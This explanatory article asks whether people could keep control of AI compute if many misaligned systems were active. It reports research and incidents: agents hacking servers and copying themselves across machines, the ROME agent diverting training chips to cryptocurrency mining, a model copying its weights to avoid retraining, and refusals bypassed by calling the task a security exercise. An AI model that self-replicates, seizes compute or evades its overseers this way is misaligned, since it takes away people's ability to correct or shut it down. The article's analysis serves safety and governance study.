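# Whether humans could control access to compute if many misaligned AI systems were acting in the world

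## What does controlling AI systems' access to compute mean?

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. For the strongest systems, nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. These chips are physical objects with owners, so people can try to stop a dangerous AI system without understanding how it works, by refusing it chips or switching off the ones it is running on. Researchers call the broader practice of governing AI through control of compute "compute governance".

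Control over compute is easiest to picture when one misbehaving system runs in one building. It is much less clear whether humans could keep that control if many AI systems were pursuing goals nobody intended, some of them were trying to get more chips, and the companies and governments that own the chips had their own reasons to leave them switched on. The answer depends partly on what AI systems can do and partly on human institutions.

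### Chips, training and running a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. The compute comes mostly from AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI models need, such as Nvidia's H100. AI chips developed from graphics processors, and the current era of AI began around 2010 to 2012, when researchers started using graphics processors to train much larger models than before. Engineers link AI chips into clusters so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

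To train a model, software processes a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, since anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Running a trained model is called inference, and running one copy takes far less compute than training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and running it only a few.

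Even so, most AI compute goes to inference, because companies run many copies of their models for many users. Inference also affects how capable a model is. Developers now let models use more compute on intermediate steps before they answer. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this technique has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A misaligned system with more chips could therefore run more copies of itself and get better work out of each one.

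### Why people see chips as a point of control

Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which is easy to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to an encryption algorithm called RSA. Chips are harder to spread, and Sastry and colleagues base their argument for compute governance on four properties of chips.

Compute is detectable, at least in large amounts. A large AI data centre can cover the area of several football fields, cost billions of dollars and require complicated permitting and power allocation. The AI supercomputers of early 2024 consumed up to dozens of megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip decides what runs on it and can, as a last resort, disconnect it from the network or the power supply. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can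 count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs.

Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, whose figures date from 2024 or earlier, report that TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that it depended on lithography machines only ASML produced, and that Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. In August 2026, Barnett still called the supply chain extremely concentrated, and wrote that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, were in relatively few large data centres.

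Governments already restrict access to compute, mostly one another's. In October 2022, the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. Sastry and colleagues think authorities could also use control over chips to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to develop it, and to enforce rules.

The four properties have limits. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Someone who finds a data centre still doesn't know which models are running there. The only way to learn that is for the owner to monitor its customers' work, which would reduce their privacy. Sastry and colleagues argue that if hackers gain access to someone else's chips, the owner can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion. But the owner can't expel an intruder it hasn't detected, and expelling an AI system from one machine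 doesn't remove copies of it on other machines.

A more basic difficulty is that compute governance works best on training. A single copy of a model needs so little compute to run that, according to Sastry and colleagues, it is extremely difficult to find the computers it runs on. They therefore argue for regulating how developers build models, because rules about use alone would not prevent the worst harms. Barnett agrees, and warns that it may be prohibitively difficult to contain a catastrophically dangerous model after training.

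Existing rules also focus on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice. None of the three imposes any obligation on inference. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

If misaligned systems are already running, their training is over, and people have to rely on controlling the compute used to run them, which proponents of compute governance consider a weak part of the approach. This control still has some use. Serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, so a system operating on a large scale is much easier to find than a single copy.

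### Misaligned systems and the scenario in question

An AI system can fail its designers without being misaligned. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls unintended behaviour misaligned only when it comes from problems with a system's objectives. A system meant to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged a price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the right objective and made a mistake. Carlsmith contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. That behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm, but the harm is limited to what the system already has the power to do.

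The grid system would become far more dangerous if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith calls this behavior misaligned power-seeking. He expects it because power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans ahead and understands how power would help it will by default have some incentive to seek it. He does not claim that every AI system plans this way.

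*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes two ways that flawed objectives can arise. One is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but fails to achieve their purpose. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle and crash repeatedly, collecting points without finishing the race. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it afterwards.

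The relevant scenario for controlling compute is one where several or many power-seeking AI systems are already active. Their owners might have deployed some of them, and others might have escaped the environments where developers were training or testing them. Carlsmith worries that companies will deploy power-seeking systems that are useful and behave well in testing, though he does not expect them to deploy systems that plainly disobey. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes good behaviour in testing weaker evidence of how a system will behave once deployed.

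The scenario also assumes that the systems are very capable but not all-powerful, since all-powerful systems could get around any control on compute. Carlsmith distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", and points out that a system can outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human organisations using the best technology, including AI tools that do what their users want.

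### Compute given and compute taken

Most AI systems run on compute that somebody deliberately gives them. A bank that uses an AI system to answer its customers pays for the chips, often by renting them from a cloud provider. Control over this compute means that the owner, the provider or a government is able and willing to withdraw it.

Whoever supplies an AI system's compute can often shut the system down. Sastry and colleagues compare this to shutting down websites that sell illegal drugs. They write that the people behind these sites often stay anonymous, so the best available remedy is to shut down the servers, and that a regulator could similarly work with a compute provider to shut down an offending AI system. It is less certain that suppliers would be willing to do this, because they provided the chips for a reason and probably still want the work done.

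A system may also take compute that nobody meant it to have. It might break into computers, rent servers with money it has earned or stolen, or talk someone into supplying them. Here control means preventing the system from getting the compute or taking it back afterwards. Carlsmith's grid system poses both problems, since it resists removal from the position its owners gave it and also hacks into other computers.

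A company can give an AI system access to compute and still lose control of how it is used. For example, the system might have a budget for cloud servers and spend part of it on running something the company never asked for. Counting the company's chips would not reveal this, so someone has to monitor what the chips are running.

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. But he finds them ready only where the operator cooperates and users have low to medium capability. The adversaries he considers are developers, operators, users and people who modify models. His ratings are therefore weak evidence about how the mechanisms would fare against a capable AI system working against its own operator.

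### Competition for power, and correction

Carlsmith treats compute as one of several routes to power. Extra chips would let a misaligned system run many copies of itself, run faster, or train new AI systems. He lists hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways to get chips. He notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, which makes manufacturing slow and conspicuous. The system might also seek money, human labour, political influence, or control of automated factories and weapons.

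An AI system can use one of these routes to gain another. It can rent servers with money, and a sympathetic employee can open an account for it. So a system that loses its chips may still have human supporters who can find it new ones, and guarding only the chips leaves the other routes open.

Carlsmith thinks that how far any such attempt gets depends on the system's ability and the strength of the opposition. A system that hacks brilliantly by the standards of 2021 may fail against the defences of its own time, which other AI systems would help to build. It would also face other misaligned systems, which might compete or cooperate with it. He thinks humans could still be in danger even if no single system came out on top, just as chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans even though no one human rules the world.

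Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system is seeking power and stop it from succeeding. Some corrections would be easy, such as a laboratory shutting down a system after seeing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. Others would be very hard, such as stopping a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

He thinks correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or even internationally coordinated bans, and societies have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, and nobody has pursued human cloning as vigorously as one might have predicted from the incentives alone.

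But he also sees several ways for correction to fail. AI capabilities may rise too fast for institutions to learn from each failure. Developers who invest in safety may fall behind rivals who do not. A misaligned system may behave well for a long time after deployment, until openly seeking power is worth the risk. And people may be unable to correct a system, or unwilling to accept the consequences of correcting it. For example, a system might have made so many backup copies that destroying them all would require shutting down the internet.

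In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. He calls the original figure subjective and highly unstable. His account is best used as a description of what the outcome depends on, since it does not measure how well AI systems acquire compute or how well people stop them.

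### What keeping control would require

On this picture, humans keep control of compute if they can do enough of three things: prevent misaligned systems from getting chips they should not have, detect the cases where prevention fails, and act on what they detect. Acting requires both the means to cut a system off and the will to use them. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, up to a point. Imperfect prevention is tolerable if somebody notices each failure while the system is still on a few known machines, but early detection does not help if the person who could shut the system down decides against it.

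Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. Barnett classifies weak enforcement between states as reversible, and the release of AI models that can run without human help as almost impossible to reverse.

Controlling a misaligned system's access to compute is harder the less compute the system needs, because it could run unnoticed in more places. It might get compute by hacking, by buying or renting it, or by persuading people to hand it over, and several misaligned systems might help one another. Companies and governments might hide AI projects from whoever is supposed to monitor them, or there might be too many projects to monitor. Even if a dangerous system is found, cutting it off may have political or military consequences that nobody in charge wants to accept. By the time they agree to act, copies may be running in too many places for a single shutdown to reach them all.

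## How much compute would these systems need?

Running an AI system takes far less compute than training it, because the computer only has to hold the finished weights in memory and pass each request through them.

Training a large model takes far more compute than running one. The European Union's threshold for training compute is 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at about 40 percent of its advertised peak for 16-bit numbers performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the threshold, and sixteen would take almost 50 years. Yet sixteen H100s are enough to run one of the largest models that anyone can download.

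In the plan Barnett describes, governments would enforce a ban on large training runs by moving the bigger clusters into monitored data centres, and could leave small clusters unmonitored. Once a dangerous model exists, they would also have to monitor every small cluster able to run it. They could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that the chips run only approved models. Deleting the model would not remove the need for this monitoring, because a government may have no way to prove to its rivals that no copies remain.

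### How many chips one copy takes

Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are stored in the chips' built-in memory, and no current chip has that much, so engineers split the weights across several linked chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of such a model needs eight of them. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a copy needs thirteen. A cluster of 10,000 H200s could therefore hold at most 1,250 copies.

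This calculation assumes that a misaligned system would be about as large as today's top open-weight models. The leading companies mostly keep the size of their models secret, and some may be larger. The calculation also assumes that the memory holds only weights. A running model always stores intermediate results for the text it is handling too, and these take up more space as the text gets longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that long conversations strain chip memory so much that operators have to move some of this data to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

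A more realistic allowance is sixteen H100s per copy, or two standard servers of eight. That leaves 280 gigabytes for working memory. One copy can handle many tasks at once, because the chips can read each weight once and apply it to all of them. If each task took 14 gigabytes of working memory, sixteen H100s could run twenty tasks at once. A thousand copies might then run 20,000 tasks at once, though each would run more slowly than if it ran alone.

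### Compression and consumer hardware

Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, though this usually makes it less accurate. If a 1-terabyte file stores its weights in 8 bits each, a 4-bit version takes 500 gigabytes, which fits on four H200s or seven H100s, not counting working memory. But Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that common number formats have already gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Storing weights with fewer bits might halve the number of chips per copy if the original used 8 bits, or quarter it if the original used 16. It would hardly help if the weights already take 4 bits each.

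Consumer hardware adds to the places where a model could run. A gaming graphics card might have 24 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model would need 21 such cards and the full one 42. These cards lack the fast links that data-centre chips have. If they were in different homes, data would have to cross the internet several times for each word the model produced, so a system could keep running this way but would be slow.

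A smaller model can avoid the problem by fitting on one card. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. If that continues, people with ordinary gaming computers will be able to run something comparable to a dangerous frontier model about a year after it appears. But the measures were mostly tests with short answers, and a model that does well on them may be worse at long tasks. The smaller model would also be a different model, so a misaligned system that wanted its own goals to survive could not assume that the smaller model shared them.

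### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Buyers need weeks or months to install chips after delivery, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million.

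The totals are uncertain. They come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which has error ranges that mostly span a factor of about two and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. It counts only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, so the totals exclude gaming cards. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times, so there may now be more than twice as much as at the end of 2025.

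Most of this compute belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies combined had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. That leaves roughly a quarter for everyone else, including smaller cloud companies.

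OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller companies rent nearly all their compute. Five chip owners could in principle cut off most of the world's AI compute, but to cut off one misaligned system they would need to know which rented chips it was using.

### What a small share could run

This estimate assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents are running and that each has 80 gigabytes of memory, as a real H100 does. If each copy of a 1-terabyte model uses sixteen chips, 0.1 percent of the stock could run 1,000 copies and 1 percent could run 10,000. Epoch AI's lower figure of 12 million gives 750 and 7,500 copies. If all 20 million chips sold were running, the same shares could run 1,250 and 12,500.

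Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table converts those estimates into numbers of copies of the same 1-terabyte model.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of the running stock | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 percent of the running stock | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 38,000 |
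| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 62,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 74,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 99,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 109,000 |
| All five developers | 6,127,000 | 383,000 |

The company figures are middle estimates, and some are very rough. Google DeepMind's, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The companies also do not spend all their compute on running models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. That second half could have run about 54,000 copies of the 1-terabyte model. A misaligned system with 0.1 percent of the world's running stock would have less than one fiftieth of that.

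Still, 0.1 percent is a lot of hardware. Sixteen thousand H100s would cost more than $500 million at their release price of $34,000 each. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 16,000 would draw about 17 megawatts, so anyone who put that many in one place would need an industrial power connection.

### Surviving

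How much compute a misaligned system needs depends on what it is trying to do, and survival takes the least. Running one copy takes sixteen H100s, which draw about as much power as fourteen American homes. Running a hundred copies, each in a different place, would take 1,600 H100s, or one ten-thousandth of the AI chips in use. None of these sites would stand out in satellite images or electricity bills.

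The weights can survive without any AI chips, since a 1-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive. But to run again, the system would need someone or something to load the weights back onto chips, either an accomplice or software set to do it when chips become available.

If a system aims only to survive, restricting compute could slow it down and limit it to few copies, but would be very unlikely to eliminate it. The chips in operation could form at most 1,600 clusters of 10,000 chips, or a million groups of sixteen.

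### Doing serious harm

Some harms depend mainly on a system's skill. One copy of a sufficiently capable model, running on a few dozen chips, might find a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, or give someone the missing step in making a biological weapon. More compute would improve its chances, because it could try many approaches at once or spend longer on each problem.

Other harms depend on how much work a system can do. To defraud millions of people, run a large organisation or fight a government's defenders over many months, a system would probably need thousands of copies. These copies could run on chips scattered across many countries and owners, because they can coordinate by sending each other text, which takes little bandwidth. The total amount of compute they use might still expose them, since someone pays for the chips and electricity, and each small theft of compute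 is another chance for an owner to notice.

### Improving itself or training successors

Some ways for an AI system to become more capable take much more compute than others. It can write better tools for itself or search for research ideas using only the chips that run its copies. Barnett worries most about this route because he thinks models able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

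The way AI companies use their own compute is a reason for doubt. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Human researchers evidently need to test many ideas on chips to find out which ones work. AI researchers may need to do the same, and a system with 16,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025. Barnett's worry is strongest if good judgement can replace most experiments, or if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Nobody yet knows how far either is true of AI systems better than today's.

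Training a frontier model from scratch is the aim that most clearly needs a large cluster. The chips constantly exchange updates to the weights during training, and ordinary internet connections are too slow to do this efficiently across thousands of scattered machines. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By that measure, 1 percent of the world's running stock of AI chips could support several such runs if the chips were linked. Frontier runs have since grown much larger, but algorithms have also improved, so a given amount of compute now produces a better model than it did in 2023.

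Better methods of distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small clusters, would make training harder to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but he concedes that competent adversaries might evade the providers' checks.

Outsiders can also locate large clusters more easily than they can check what is running on them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its researchers had used satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A training run on 16,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 2 percent of the site's compute, so satellite images would not reveal it.

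### How much a small share matters

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about how dangerous a system with 0.1 percent of the world's compute would be. One reason to think it would be weak is that its opponents would have far more compute. Carlsmith argued that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on the strength of the opposition. The five developers alone could run almost 400 times as many copies as the system could, and use them to find its hiding places and repair the software flaws it relied on.

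The gap would also widen. If the system kept the same chips for two years while the world's stock grew 2.6 times a year, its share would fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.015 percent. Its opponents would also have newer models. To keep up, it would have to keep acquiring chips, and each acquisition would risk detection.

However, the owners of the other 99.9 percent use their chips to run chatbots, recommend videos and train new models, and would lose money if they diverted much of this compute to fighting a misaligned system. The system could devote all its chips to one purpose and choose where to attack, whereas the defenders would have to protect many targets. A weak system might also wait, and could become dangerous later if it survives until it finds a better algorithm or someone gives it more compute.

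I find the comparison with the rest of the world's compute reassuring only if most of that compute runs systems that do what people want.

If OpenAI deployed a misaligned model of this size to its users, the model might already be running on about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Stealing 16,000 chips would increase its compute by less than 2 percent, although those chips would keep running after OpenAI switched off its own.

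## Could AI systems take compute by hacking?

A misaligned AI system could try to break into computers that have AI chips. To run a copy of itself on one, it would have to get into the computer, check that its chips were suitable, copy its weights there, start the copy running and avoid being noticed. Researchers have tested AI systems on most of these stages, usually against weak defences or none.

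### Copying onto an open machine

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the middle stages in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 language models to software that let the models run commands on a computer. They told each system to make a separate, running copy of itself on a target machine, without explaining how. The target had only basic software, so the systems had to work out what was missing and install it.

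Each system had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. One of them used a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with model size, from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested their own models on separate parts of the task and judged the risk minimal.

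The main objection to the Fudan experiment is that it didn't test whether AI systems could break into a computer. The systems already had access to the target, and the researchers had told them to copy themselves. The original and the copy ran in isolated containers on the same physical server, so the weights never had to cross the internet, and nobody was trying to stop the systems. Under those conditions, replication is mostly a matter of installing software, which an administrator could do with a script.

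Pan and colleagues also describe runs in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. They built that scenario to test whether this could happen, so it is poor evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. The experiment does show that by early 2025 even fairly small models could sometimes install and start themselves on a machine they could reach.

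### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, added hacking to a test of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which AI agents were told to hack a server, take its login details and install a working model there. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act and see the results. Earlier tests such as RepliBench had scored the necessary skills separately.

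The open-weight models in the study were versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and they copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not copy theirs, because those weights stay on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table gives results for the first target and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
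|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, left a working copy in 33 percent of runs. GPT-5, released seven months earlier, never did.

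When the Claude models failed, it was usually after the break-in. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took control of the server every time but rarely got the new copy to answer a question. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, usually did both.

Leaving out refusals raises the rates for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 runs, so it left a working copy in only 7 percent of all runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by describing the task as a security exercise. The rates that leave out refusals are the relevant ones for this scenario, because a misaligned system that wanted to spread would not refuse.

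A new copy can also attack the next machine. When Air and colleagues started from copies that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed, the success rate was 9 percent against a second target and 6 percent against a third. They then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first one. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. The copies repeated this until the model was running on the fourth machine, 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start. The researchers then ended the experiment. They describe only one such chain and give no success rate.

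The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw of a kind common in real software, and each stored its login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The machines had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. The prompt named the target, and they had set up each machine in the chain so that this name led to the next victim. Every target also had suitable chips and enough disk space.

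Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable, and are easy to hack, though they did not test this. Few servers on the internet have such chips, but the number is growing.

The paper's figures suggest that a low success rate would not be enough to stop the spread. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the paper cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts. At a 6 percent success rate, that would produce about 14 new copies. But the copy would need 240 suitable and poorly defended servers to attack, and it would have to go undetected for as long as an ordinary intruder does, despite making so many attempts.

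### Moving a larger model

The Qwen models in Palisade's study needed two H100s or one A100, an older Nvidia chip. A 1-terabyte model would need about sixteen linked H100s, which would cost more than $500,000 at their release price. An owner who paid that much is more likely to monitor them.

Larger weights also take longer to transfer. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. One terabyte would take more than two hours at that speed, and 22 hours at a tenth of it. An AI system could wait that long, but the owner would have more time to notice the transfer.

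For a misaligned system whose weights are secret, the first theft might be the hardest, because the system would have to get its own weights out of its developer's data centre. Air and colleagues note that it might instead train a smaller model to imitate it, or use a different model as a substitute. Either model would be easier to run but might have different goals. An open-weight system wouldn't have to steal its weights, because they are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, instead of copying them from its own machine.

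### How fast hacking ability is growing

Palisade's targets were easy, so its results show little about whether AI systems could break into a well-defended network. The best evidence on that question comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

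Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time. None of the tasks would take an expert more than 12 hours, so AISI could no longer use them to measure the limit of its ability.

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview in April and concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended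 networks once it had access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. The designers planted no route through it, and its protections included software that looked for attacks on each machine. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

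Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human or AI responded to alarms, and one standard Windows protection was off. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no passwords. The task ended once they took administrative control of one part of the network, so the test did not cover copying weights or running a model there.

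Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

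Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra could discover and exploit previously unreported flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one in a widely used database system and others in mobile devices. OpenAI's agents also broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that models anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the gap stays that size, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would arrive in early 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

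### Misusing chips from the inside

A system that already runs on a company's chips can misuse them without hacking anything. The best-known example is ROME, an experimental coding agent trained by a team linked to Alibaba. It is fairly small, with 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an AI agent. Alibaba Cloud's firewall repeatedly flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alarms kept returning across several training runs, so the developers compared the times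 of the alarms with the agent's logs. The traffic coincided with periods when ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

In one case, ROME opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall and control the server remotely. The developers also write that it diverted chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describe the mining only as an attempt. Semafor adds that ROME was stopped after the alarms.

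The developers have good evidence that ROME's actions caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why ROME acted that way. Nobody prompted it to mine or to open the outside connection, and its tasks required neither. The developers call both "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards an agent for successful results. ROME may have learned to acquire resources because they are useful for many goals. It might also have imitated mining code from its training data, or run harmful code it found in the software it was working on. The developers describe no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. They also do not say how much compute the mining used or who would have received the money.

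The ROME incident shows that an agent can divert compute without anyone asking it to, on chips its developers thought they controlled, though ROME did not copy itself to another computer. The developers learned of the diversion from the firewall, and their measurements of the training had shown nothing wrong.

Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to escape by copying its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 percent. They also report that by the end of 2025, AISI had not seen models spontaneously try to replicate themselves in its evaluations.

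### Using other people's AI services

A hacker can also use someone else's AI chips without installing a model on them. Many organisations run AI models on their own servers, and some leave those servers open to anyone on the internet. Others pay a company such as OpenAI for access to its models, and hackers can steal the digital keys that grant this access. In either case, the hacker sends requests to the model and the victim pays for the answers. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking", after the large language models involved.

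In October 2026, the security company Symantec described a criminal agent that planned its attacks this way. People had built its tools and written its instructions, and it was not an AI system that had escaped or formed its own plans. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the operators told the agent to look for new victims, steal data and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

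Symantec discovered the agent through a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their full instructions. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not how often it succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from various parties trying to find open AI services or use stolen keys, so the number does not measure this agent's activity. The researchers found no new hacking methods. They considered the agent notable because it combined known methods and needed little skill from its operators.

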